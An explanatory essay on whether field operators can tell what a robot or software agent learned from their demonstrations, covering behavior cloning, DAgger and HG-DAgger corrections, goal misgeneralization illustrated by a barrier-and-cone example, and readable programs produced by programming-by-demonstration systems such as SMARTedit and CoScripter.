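# Can field operators tell what a robot actually learned from their demonstrations?

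## Teaching a robot by demonstration and how it can learn the wrong thing

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, means teaching a robot a task by showing it what to do instead of writing a program. A person performs the task repeatedly while a computer records what the robot's sensors pick up and what the person makes the robot do. Each recording is a demonstration. A learning algorithm then uses the demonstrations to produce a policy, the rule that determines what the robot does based on what it senses. Many tasks are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

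The method also lets people who cannot program teach robots. A field operator is someone who uses a robot or a software agent in their own work and is neither a programmer nor a machine learning engineer. Examples include a soldier with a ground vehicle, a worker on an assembly line, and a clerk with a stack of invoices. People's Daily Online's *手取り足取りでロボットに「仕事」を教える体験とは？* (2026) describes a new factory job in which workers stand next to a robot and teach it hands-on, without writing algorithms or studying AI models. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports on factory workers in India whose employers ask them to wear cameras while they work. These workers supply data but are not teachers in the same sense, because wearing a camera does not let them see or correct the robot's attempts.

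A robot can copy every demonstration well and still have learned a different rule from the one its teacher intended. Can the teacher find that out before the robot is deployed?

### Ways of teaching

A teacher can show a robot arm a motion by moving the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or steering it from a distance (teleoperation), for instance with a virtual reality controller or a spacemouse, a one-handed joystick that controls movement in every direction. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, had twelve students try all of these. The students needed less practice to guide the arm by hand and found it the most intuitive, but most would rather steer remotely if they had to collect a lot of data, because moving the arm by hand is tiring. All twelve studied computer science or engineering, so their preferences are only a rough guide to those of line workers.

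The recording can differ from what the teacher did. While a person moves the arm by hand, its motors are passive, so the log holds positions but no motor commands. Li and colleagues had to play each motion back on the robot to work out the commands. Where the arm had to press hard, as on the pump of a sanitizer bottle, the playback could fall short of the original motion.

Office software can also be taught by demonstration. In July 2026 Anthropic released the "Teach Claude a skill" feature. According to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026), users record their screen and narrate a task, and Claude can then reuse the workflow.

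Teachers usually continue teaching after the first demonstrations. A correction is an intervention the teacher makes during or after the robot's own attempt, which the robot then learns from. In DAgger, the best-known scheme, the robot runs its current policy, the teacher supplies the right actions for the situations it encountered, and the algorithm adds those answers to the demonstrations and trains again. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the teacher instead takes the controls when things go badly. Teachers can also rate the robot's attempts. Gao and colleagues describe systems that learn a graded score from a person's choices between pairs of attempts, and others that fit a classifier to examples of success and failure.

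### What comes out of the teaching

The most direct method is behavior cloning, which copies actions. Gao and colleagues write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is what the robot has sensed up to some moment, $g$ is the task, and $a$ is the action the teacher took. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives that action a probability. The loss is larger when the policy makes the teacher's actions less probable, on average over the demonstrations. The loss has no term for the teacher's reasons, so two policies that give the teacher's actions the same probabilities throughout $D$ have the same loss, however differently they would behave in situations outside $D$.

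A policy with a low loss may not even succeed at its task, because small errors carry the robot into positions that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this drift as one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. Corrections are a standard remedy because they supply the right action in positions the robot actually reaches.

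Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function, a score over outcomes, under which the teacher's behavior would be optimal. It then looks for a policy that maximizes that score. The textbook's example is driving across a city as fast as possible. Behavior cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection and can fail at one the teacher never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which also applies to new streets.

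Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$. Setting every weight to zero fits any demonstrations, because all behavior, including the teacher's, is then equally good. If two features always occur together in the demonstrations, only the sum of their weights matters, and the demonstrations don't show how to divide it. Algorithms break such ties by some principle, such as preferring the explanation that fits while assuming as little else as possible, but the reward they choose may not be the one the teacher had in mind.

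In programming by demonstration, software turns a user's recorded actions into a reusable procedure, such as opening an invoice, copying the total, and pasting it into the next row. Robotics writers sometimes use the name for imitation learning as a whole, as *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) does. A person can read a procedure that consists of written steps, unlike the weights of a neural network, but the recording is still ambiguous. If every recorded invoice had its total on the third line, "copy the third line" and "copy the line marked Total" fit the recording equally well.

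Many current robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers train it on large general collections of data, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on demonstrations of the specific job. Gao and colleagues report 10 to 150 demonstrations for adapting one such model, OpenVLA, to tasks on a particular arm, and 5 to over 100 hours for another, π0. BMW and the start-up mimic robotics tried a related approach, using a model that had already learned from video of people handling parts. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) reports that after two hours of demonstrations by an operator, the robot completed the final stage of a job, setting foam covers in a narrow row, in 31 of 40 trials.

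Pretraining saves the teacher a great deal of work, but much of what shapes the robot's behavior then comes from data the teacher has never seen. Even teachers who remember their own demonstrations perfectly can no longer work out from those alone what the robot will do.

### Competent and wrong

When a gripper closes on air or a vehicle stalls and twitches, anyone watching can tell that the robot is not ready. In misgeneralization, by contrast, the robot behaves competently in new situations but follows a different rule from the one its teacher meant.

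*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one simulated agent. The agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that always did so. It learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent still steered skillfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and scored lower than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the points it was losing.

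According to Shah and colleagues, this can happen whenever two learned functions both do well on the training data but differ later. Which function training produces depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random numbers that training starts from. So two robots with identical demonstrations could in principle learn different rules. "Rule" and "goal" here describe only behavior, and the definition does not require that the robot represents a goal or wants anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an incompetent agent risks accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

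### The barrier and the cone

Suppose an operator teaches a supply vehicle to stop at barriers by driving it around a training ground and stopping at 20 of them. Whoever set up the ground had put an orange cone beside each barrier, and she didn't think about the cones. The vehicle could learn to stop at barriers or to stop at cones, since both rules fit all 20 stops.

| Situation | "Stop at barriers" | "Stop at cones" |
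|---|---|---|
| Barrier with a cone (all 20 demonstrations) | stops | stops |
| Open road | drives on | drives on |
| Barrier without a cone | stops | drives into the barrier |
| Cone without a barrier | drives on | stops |

The cone is a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in the demonstrations but is not what the task depends on. This is a plausible problem for real robots. According to Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, vision-language-action models remain highly sensitive to irrelevant features of their surroundings.

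The operator would learn nothing new from a twenty-first barrier with a cone, or even a hundredth. She needs a distinguishing situation, in which the intended rule and the wrongly learned rule call for different actions. A lone cone would do, but she might mistake the needless stop for caution. A barrier without a cone is the more important test, because a vehicle that had learned to stop only for cones would not stop there. Corrections alone don't solve this, because the vehicle never does anything she would want to correct while she practices on the same ground.

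*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea for agents that learn from reward. It considers a true goal and a proxy goal. For a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in one corner, the true goal could be "go to the cheese" and the proxy "go to the corner." A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. Training in such situations gives the agent no incentive to abandon the proxy goal.

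A few distinguishing situations may not be enough either. Let $\alpha$ be their share of the training situations, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far training may stop short of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that counts as good enough pursues the proxy goal in every situation. Applied loosely to the vehicle, this means that if one stop in a hundred has a bare barrier and training may end at 99% correct, the cone rule passes. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

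### What the teacher gets to see

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, supply a notation that puts the teacher into the picture along with the robot. It has five parts, and the vehicle can illustrate each of them:

- The whole task, $B$: every way the robot should be able to do the job. Here, stopping at any barrier it may meet.
- The demonstrations given, $b$: the 20 stops.
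- Everything the robot would do, $R$: its behavior in every situation, including all those that never come up while someone is watching.
- The attempts the teacher sees, $r$: a handful of test runs, a test run being one complete attempt at the task.
- The teacher's estimate, $\tilde R$: what she believes the robot would do, built from the attempts she saw and from whatever she already assumed about robots. This is the teacher's mental model.

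Sena and Howard score teaching by its efficacy, $|R \cap B| / |B|$, the share of the task that the robot can do. They divide efficacy by the number of demonstrations to get efficiency. The teacher never observes $R$. She has only $r$, which is usually far smaller.

Suppose the vehicle goes to a depot with 100 barriers, ten of them without cones. With the cone rule, it stops at the other 90, so its efficacy is 0.9. The operator watches it approach ten barriers picked at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that all ten have cones is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, and in that case she sees ten successes and would reasonably estimate the efficacy at 1. If she tests it on the training ground instead, the chance is 100%, because every barrier there has a cone.

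The notation also distinguishes three ways teaching can go wrong. A demonstration may be incorrect, or it may be ambiguous, which for Sena and Howard means so similar to earlier ones that it adds little or nothing. The teacher may also stop before demonstrating every part of the task because she overestimates what the robot can do. The operator at the barriers drove flawlessly, but she gave near-repeats and never demonstrated the bare barrier.

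Efficacy ignores whatever the robot does outside the task, which suits the vehicle less well than the robot Sena and Howard had in mind. That robot removes unhealthy plants from a tray, and it does no harm if it can also pick plants just beyond the edge. A vehicle could do harm outside its task, for example by halting in the middle of a junction because someone left a cone there.

### Three meanings of "can tell"

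The question of whether an operator "can tell" what a robot learned covers several abilities, and an experiment on one of them may show little about the others.

An operator may be able to predict the robot's action in a new case. Prediction is easy to score, but the score depends on which cases are tested. If a vehicle learned to follow cones, an operator who thinks it learned the barrier rule will still predict its actions perfectly as long as the cones are there.

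The operator may be able to name the rule the robot follows. This is harder, and she needs it to repair the fault, because once she knows that the vehicle stops at cones, she also knows which demonstration to add. Even when she names the rule correctly, she could still make wrong predictions, for example by misjudging whether the vehicle's camera will detect a cone in fog.

Or the operator may know when the robot is not ready. She needs this ability to decide whether to use the robot, and she can have it without the other two. If she once saw the vehicle roll past a bare barrier, she has reason to hold it back even if she has no idea why it happened. Someone who rejects every robot would catch every faulty one without having this ability, so a fair measure must also count the sound robots an operator rejects.

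### Four views

People who work on this problem fall into roughly four camps over what it takes for a field operator to tell what a robot learned from demonstrations.

- Watching and correcting is enough: a teacher who sees the robot try the task again and again, and steps in when it errs, learns what she needs to know along the way.
- Teachers can judge what they can read, so the learning should end in a program whose steps and conditions are legible to someone who does not write code.
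- The robot must show the teacher what it has learned, by presenting revealing situations or explaining its behavior, because the attempts she happens to see will not expose the fault.
- Trained specialists should approve what was learned, since operators can supply good demonstrations without being equipped to verify the result.

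## The view that watching and correcting the robot is enough

People who think watching and correcting is enough argue that operators don't need a theory of what the robot has learned, because they can already recognize its mistakes. An assembly worker can see that a part is crooked, and a driver notices when a vehicle drifts toward the ditch. They watch the robot try, step in when it goes wrong, and watch again once it has learned from the correction. On this view, a wrong rule will sooner or later produce a wrong action, and the operator is the person best placed to recognize and fix it, so the robot is ready once she has nothing left to correct.

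There is good evidence that corrections fix errors that further demonstrations leave in place. It is less clear whether the teacher can also tell from them what the robot has learned.

### Why corrections work better than more demonstrations

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, in which the teacher repeatedly supplies the right actions for situations the robot reached, and the algorithm retrains on them. In early rounds, the teacher can also choose the robot's action on a random share of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in situations it can't recover from.

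The benefit comes from the way errors add up. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step costs at most 1, and a copied policy errs with probability $p$ in the situations the teacher visited. An error at any step can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it gets all the remaining steps wrong, so its expected cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2p$. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger, given enough rounds, limits this extra cost to $uTp$ plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $p$ is the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterward.

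In a task of 200 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit for copying is 40, while DAgger's is 1 plus the constant if $u$ is 5. This advantage depends on the robot being able to recover from a mistake. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's limit is no better than the one for copying.

Ross and colleagues also had a person steer a kart around a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart. With plain copying, more laps didn't reduce falls, because most laps were very similar and didn't teach the kart how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so the policy never learned how to get unstuck.

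DAgger requires a human teacher to keep giving the right action even though she doesn't decide which actions are carried out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes her answers worse, because people rely on the vehicle's response to steer. In their variant, the robot drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. She then takes over until she decides to hand back control. The algorithm adds only what she did while in control to the earlier data, then retrains.

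Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars. They started with 10,000 recorded actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the copied policy had one collision and left the road six times. They acknowledge that this was too little driving for firm conclusions, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation. In its last round, the driver had fewer corrections to make because the policy was staying out of trouble by itself. Supporters of this view want teachers to rely on that drop in corrections as their signal.

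### Learning from a push

When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, a conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

Their robot scores a path $\xi$ as $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. $\Phi$ lists how much the path has of each feature, such as closeness to the table, and $\theta$ holds the weights. The robot plans the best path $\xi_r$ under its current estimate of the weights, $\hat\theta$. A push bends this into a new path $\xi_h$, which the robot takes to be the one the person would have preferred. It then updates its weights:

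$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much one push changes the weights. Features with higher values on the pushed path gain weight, and the robot replans the whole path.

Suppose the robot is carrying a cup too high, its weight on closeness to the table is 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A downward push raises closeness from 0.2 to 0.6, so the weight becomes 0.2 and the robot favors lower paths for the rest of the trip. But if the same push accidentally tips the cup, lowering its uprightness from 0.9 to 0.7, the robot also learns something nobody meant to teach, because its weight on uprightness drops by 0.1.

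Losey and colleagues had ten people, all with technical backgrounds, push a robot arm to correct it when it carried a cup at a tilt, too high above the table, or over a laptop. Participants first saw the path the arm was supposed to follow. Each worked with one robot that learned from pushes and another that only yielded to them. They pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and it did the task better. They also rated how well each robot had understood them on a seven-point scale. The learning robot averaged 5.1 and the other 1.7.

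But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easily they could anticipate its response to corrections at 4.7, compared with 4.9 for the other robot, which is not a significant difference. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode, and then do things correctly." These are impressions, since nobody had to predict the robot's next move, but they suggest that people can teach a robot successfully without getting much better at anticipating what it will do.

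A second study, with twelve people, dealt with accidental lessons like the tipped cup. One robot updated all its weights after a push, and the other updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The second robot's weights moved in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo what they had taught. This is better evidence for the loop, because people's sense of having taught something wrong matched what had happened to the weights. However, Losey and colleagues had told participants that the robot took into account the cup's angle and its distance from the table, and an operator teaching a vision-language-action model has no such list of features.

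### Rehearsing until the robot is ready

Soldiers might use the same loop in the field. In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020), Army researcher Craig Lennon imagines a robot that has learned to cross danger areas but has never crossed a river with its current load. While rehearsing a mission, a soldier finds a river in a friendly area and steers the loaded robot across by remote control. The soldier repeats the demonstration "until the system can provide assurance" that it has learned to cross safely and by the proper tactical procedure. The robot could then cross a river by itself on the mission without going home for checking first.

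In this scenario, the soldier's assurance comes from the system as well as from watching the robot. The Army and the University of Texas at Austin planned a robot that would continually update a numerical estimate of its own ability at the new task. Lennon was describing only a plan, though the Army has also run experiments on robots that learn navigation from people.

HG-DAgger is one way to build such an estimate from the teacher's takeovers. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt each time the driver took over, and set a threshold at the average for the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the policy collided about one-twelfth as often per meter when it started in situations below the threshold as in situations above it. Gao and colleagues describe related schemes in which the robot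 asks for help when an estimate crosses a threshold, and these work only as well as the estimate.

Disagreement between networks mostly detects unfamiliar situations, so it can miss faults like the cone rule. Several networks that had all learned to stop at cones could all choose, with low uncertainty, to drive into a barrier without cones.

Giving corrections may not take much skill. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface on which the user draws a path or marks a point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction, and a model turns this into robot movements. After a five-minute introduction, six volunteers who had never used it each tried five times to get a robot to put bread in a toaster. They got about as far through the task as experienced users did, and much further than the robot got alone.

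The experienced users intervened less often. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the users' familiarity with the policy, which lets them foresee and prevent failures instead of recovering afterward. If that's right, people develop a working sense of where a robot goes wrong just by using it, as this view assumes. But the test was small, and it measured how well people helped the robot during the task, not whether they could say what it had learned.

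### What the teacher may never see

Operators can correct the robot only in situations it meets while somebody is watching. DAgger's guarantee has the same limit. It covers the unfamiliar positions that the robot's own errors lead to in the surroundings where it practices, but not a move from a training ground where every barrier has a cone to a depot where some don't.

Even an attentive teacher may also fail to correct a wrong rule. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and looked at when they took over. The quality of the robot's actions was nearly the same at those moments as at other times, but people stepped in when it had recently stalled or lost ground. This works for a robot that fumbles, but a vehicle that has learned the cone rule makes steady progress toward a bare barrier until the moment it should have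 braked. Kelly and colleagues themselves warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human can't quickly recognize danger and react to it.

An operator who prevents a failure can also miss the fault that would have caused it. Suppose she sees a bare barrier ahead and brakes early. HG-DAgger stores her braking, so the algorithm gets the example it was missing, but she doesn't find out whether the vehicle would have stopped by itself. She may have repaired a fault she never knew about. Or one example may not have been enough to repair it, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can tolerate a wrong rule when the situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. She can't tell which happened unless she lets the vehicle approach another bare barrier without her help.

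This also makes the number of corrections a poor gauge of readiness, since it can fall when either the robot improves or the teacher gets more practice. When Zou and colleagues retrained three policies on steered attempts at the bread task, the average number of interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47 while success rates rose, so the robots had improved. But in their comparison of new and experienced users, everyone worked with the same policy, and the experienced users intervened less.

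Some algorithms, such as the one in *MILE* (2025), also treat the absence of an intervention as information about the robot's action. But if the teacher doesn't intervene at a barrier with a cone, that supports the cone rule just as much as the barrier rule.

Teachers may also expect too much of a correction. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a teacher who has corrected a robot may assume that it won't make the same mistake again. If the robot retrains only after a batch of corrections, as in DAgger and HG-DAgger, the teacher may also be unsure which corrections taught it the task.

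Corrections can even make a robot worse. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 14 people with little robotics experience correct a robot arm on one of two tasks. After retraining on the HG-DAgger corrections for one task, scooping almonds into a bag, the robot never completed it. A method that blended the person's commands with the robot's own did improve performance, though less than data from trained demonstrators did. The participants never worked with a robot retrained on their own corrections, so a supporter of watching and correcting can fairly reply that they would have noticed the decline and changed their approach. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies in which skilled operators give the corrections. Smith and colleagues note that this is the usual practice, and that the operators are often the researchers themselves.

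### Seeing what the robot would have done

One way to keep prevention from hiding a robot's faults is to show the operator the action she prevented. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned motion in the workspace. The plan keeps updating after she takes over, so she can see what the robot would be doing without her.

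Averaged over tasks and amounts of training data, one type of policy succeeded in 70.3% of attempts with this method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. The gain depended on training that also used the plans the operator had rejected. When the robot only copied the corrections, using previews to collect them raised success on two tasks, lowered it on a third and made no difference on the fourth. Each preview also covers only the next 1.5 seconds in the current situation. On a training ground where every barrier has a cone, the operator would see a correct plan every time, even if the robot had learned to respond to the cones instead of the barriers.

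So the situations have to change, and supporters of the loop reply that the teacher can vary rehearsals as much as she likes. Kelly and colleagues randomized the lane of each parked car and shifted its position by up to five meters. Zou and colleagues trained a robot to push a ball across five layouts and then moved it to a sixth. With a person steering, it got through the new layout, and retraining on the steered attempts raised its success rate there. The operator could also remove some of the cones, put up a foam barrier that does no damage, and keep her hands off the controls.

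The more often she brakes early at bare barriers, the more likely she is never to see how the vehicle behaves at one. If one barrier in ten is bare and she lets the vehicle handle 30 random approaches alone, that chance is $0.9^{30}$, about 4%. If she brakes early at half of the bare barriers, it rises to $0.95^{30}$, about 21%.

Varied rehearsal works well for the features the teacher thinks to vary. She has to suspect that the cones matter, or happen to move them. If every barrier on the training ground also has red stripes, moving the cones will not expose a vehicle that stops only for stripes. Experiments are needed to show how well teachers choose such tests.

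## The view that teachers can judge a learned program they can read

An operator who can read the rule a robot follows doesn't have to guess which features to vary in a test. If the vehicle's policy were a line of text reading "stop when an orange cone is ahead," she could see the mistake at her desk and fix it by changing a word or two. She could also use the rule to work out how the vehicle would respond to barriers it has never encountered, whereas test runs show her only a few attempts.

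This is the case for end-user programming, which gives non-programmers tools to make programs for their own work. The teacher demonstrates the task as before, without having to write code. Software turns the demonstration into steps, and she checks them as she would check a new colleague's written instructions. She can also show them to someone else who knows the job. This works only if she can recognize a wrong step and the machine does what the steps describe.

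### How software turns a demonstration into rules

*Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that turns a few examples of a repetitive edit into a program. SMARTedit treats each editing action as a function that takes the editor's state before the action (the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and any selected text) and returns the state after it. It compares only the two states, so it makes no difference whether the user moved the cursor with the mouse or the arrow keys.

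A demonstration therefore supplies pairs of states, an input $i$ and an output $o$. The version space $V$ is the set of all functions that SMARTedit can express and that fit every pair so far:

$$V = \{\,h \in H : h(i) = o \ \text{ for every } (i,o) \in D\,\}$$

Here $H$ contains every function the software could learn, and $D$ contains the demonstrated pairs. A new pair can remove functions from $V$ but never add any.

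$H$ has to be very large to be useful, so Lau and colleagues build it from small version spaces using three operations, which make up the "algebra." A union pools alternatives, such as moving to a certain row or moving to a certain word. A join puts actions in sequence. A transform adapts a general function, such as adding a constant, to a particular use, such as moving down some number of rows. When SMARTedit can check each action separately, it doesn't need to list every combination. If six rules fit the first action and five fit the second, it stores 11 rules to represent the 30 two-step programs that fit the demonstration.

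### One demonstration, several programs

*Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues) describes a user who wants to delete the hidden comments in a web page's code. Each comment starts with `<!--` and ends with `-->`. She moves the cursor from the start of the line to just before the first comment, which happens to follow the word "sample," and deletes the comment. The second comment follows a different word and starts in a different column.

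| Rule for placing the cursor | After one demonstration | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Go to column 19 | fits | ruled out |
| Go to just after the next "sample" | fits | ruled out |
| Go to just after the next "e" | ruled out | ruled out |
| Go to just before the next `<` | fits | fits |
| Go to just before the next `<!--` | fits | fits |

The "e" rule fails immediately because the line contains the word "some," and the cursor would have stopped there. At the second comment, SMARTedit put the cursor in the right place, but with a probability of only 40%. It calculates the probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that lead to it:

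$$P(o \mid i) = \sum_{h \in V,\ h(i)=o} P(h)$$

At the third comment, SMARTedit gave its predicted cursor position a probability of 100%, even though four rules still fit. The rules searched for `<`, `<!`, `<!-` and `<!--`, and all four put the cursor in the same place.

Suppose the next paragraph has a bold word before its comment. Bold text in HTML starts with `<b>`, so the first rule would put the cursor there, and the next step could delete everything from the bold word to the end of the comment. The bold word is a distinguishing situation, but a user who has watched three correct deletions has no reason to expect this mistake.

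SMARTedit also displays the most likely rule in a bar above the text. In the 2001 article, which uses a slightly different file, the first rule it displayed was to move to just after the letters "ample," because the designers had made five-character search strings the most likely and the word "sample" came before the first comment. A user who reads this rule can tell that it isn't what she meant, even on a page where the cursor lands in the right place by luck. She can then ask for the next guess. This is an advantage over watching the program run, although the bar shows only one of the rules that still fit.

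Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing jobs, with one of the researchers giving the demonstrations. In 18 of them, one or two examples were enough for the program to get all the remaining repetitions right. The slowest job was converting an array of numbers from one format to another. After two examples, the program handled the third through eighteenth repetitions correctly, so someone judging by behavior alone would have seen 16 straight successes. It failed on the nineteenth, which was the first to run across the end of a row. Two rules that had produced the same result until then now produced different ones, and the wrong rule had the higher probability. If the nineteenth repetition had been among the examples, three would have been enough.

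### Readable to whom?

Tessa Lau's *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008) compares SMARTedit with two other programming by demonstration (PBD) systems she had helped develop. Users of a SMARTedit version built into a word processor objected to the wording of instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1," which made text bold. They thought a summary such as "delete all hyperlinks" would be easier to understand than a string of small commands. They also wanted to change steps directly, for example to set a different font size, but SMARTedit required another example.

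The second system, Sheepdog, gave its users no readable program. In *Sheepdog*, Lau, Bergman and colleagues set out to capture technical support procedures, such as fixing a laptop's network settings, by recording several experts doing the same job under different conditions. The system stored each procedure as a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which step comes next given what is on the screen. The only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. The system administrators meant to use Sheepdog worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy is little comfort if the remaining 1% can be destructive. The administrators' worry is a good argument for readable programs, because a test run can itself do the damage.

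CoScripter, the third system, recorded what people did in a web browser as plain text, with steps such as "click the Search button." Users could change what a script did by editing the words. The technology writer Jon Udell (2007) describes in *the social scripting continuum* how he tried a script for updating a Facebook status. It stopped at a step meant to click a "Password" button, which the page didn't have. He changed the word to "Login," and the script worked.

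The repair took one word and no new demonstration. However, Udell found the fault because the script failed, not by reading it beforehand, though it had only seven steps. He suspected that Lau had planted the error to see whether people were paying attention.

Ordinary office staff could read the steps. In *CoScripter*, Leshed, Haber and colleagues studied the system's use in a large company and interviewed a manager who pasted recorded steps into emails as instructions for colleagues who had never used it. The company's employees could also look at and improve one another's scripts on a shared site, but they rarely provided this safeguard. People other than the creator had edited, rated, tagged or commented on fewer than 10% of the scripts.

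### Right words, wrong action

CoScripter accepted loose wording and worked out what each step probably meant. According to Leshed and colleagues, one user's script included the step "click the Health link." When a page had no link with that name, CoScripter clicked a random one. The step was clear and correct, so nobody reading it would have objected. Four of the eight regular users interviewed had problems with CoScripter misinterpreting instructions.

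One wrong action in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong. Lau observed that this confused users, because CoScripter still displayed a message that the script had finished successfully. Few people watched closely enough to notice the error. One user Leshed and colleagues interviewed had scheduled his script to run in the background six times every working day, and he no longer saw CoScripter's interface.

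A stricter program would have prevented some of this confusion by stopping when it couldn't find the Health link. But the confusion shows that reading the program can't replace watching it run, since a teacher who has approved the steps still needs to know whether the machine carried them out.

Simple steps also limit what a script can do. Five of the eight regular users wanted more advanced features, such as repetition and "if this, then that" conditions. Bogart, Burnett and Cypher examined more than 1,400 CoScripter scripts from the internet and found that users had invented workarounds to repeat steps and to apply a script to new cases. Leshed and colleagues warn that running a script with loops and conditions might feel like using a debugger, a tool for programmers.

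SMARTedit's small user study supports the same conclusion. Lau and colleagues gave six computer science students a task that needed one loop inside another. One student completed it that way, and another avoided the nested loop by going through the text twice. The other four failed because they didn't keep track of when to leave the inner loop, which they had assumed SMARTedit would learn by itself. This matters for the vehicle because "stop at barriers" is a condition, which a flat list of recorded actions can't express. A program that can express it is harder to read than such a list.

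### Checking the steps before a robot moves

The best evidence that people without much training can find errors by reading comes from *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study that used no robot. In the study, 21 people, 12 of whom had programmed before, learned to use Tabula, a tablet tool. The user speaks an instruction, such as "put the groceries in the kitchen," and draws a path on a floor plan. The software fills in whatever is missing. For this instruction, it adds that the robot must first pick up the groceries in the garage and that they belong in the kitchen cabinet. It then lists the steps.

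A user who programs a robot by speaking and sketching faces a problem similar to that of someone who teaches by demonstration, because the software adds things she never specified. After 26 minutes of tutorial videos, participants thought aloud while they programmed a robot to put away a toy, bring in groceries and direct party guests to the kitchen or the bathroom. They then made up a task of their own.

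The list of steps was the participants' only way to check a program, and they relied on it heavily. Six participants wanted to redo or revise their programs after reading the steps. One called the result "obviously" wrong and knew exactly why. Another read the list after each addition and used it to plan the next one. But one participant couldn't tell from the steps what one of the recordings was supposed to do.

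Stegner and colleagues didn't plant faults or count the ones participants missed, so their study doesn't show what share of errors people find this way. The errors participants caught were easy to see because they talked about them, but participants wouldn't have mentioned errors they didn't notice.

Participants were also divided about the software's additions. Eleven spoke well of them and 13 disliked them, with four people in both groups. One complained that they didn't know exactly what the robot would assume. Stegner and colleagues recommend labeling the steps that the software added and letting users ask why one step comes before another. Labels would draw users' attention to the steps most likely to differ from what they meant.

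A program can be exactly what the teacher wanted and still rely on assumptions about the world that are no longer true, such as where a cabinet is. Four participants felt it was their job to make the house match the program, for instance by ensuring that a container was where the robot would look for it.

### Recorded office work for AI agents

AI agents have solved much of the vocabulary problem. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Record & Replay for its agent Codex, which learns a recurring task, such as filing an expense report, from one recorded demonstration. OpenAI calls the result an "inspectable, editable skill" (quoted in Times of AI). According to *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex captures the user's actions and window contents, then drafts a text file that explains the logic of the task instead of listing where she clicked. The file appears on screen for her to review and refine.

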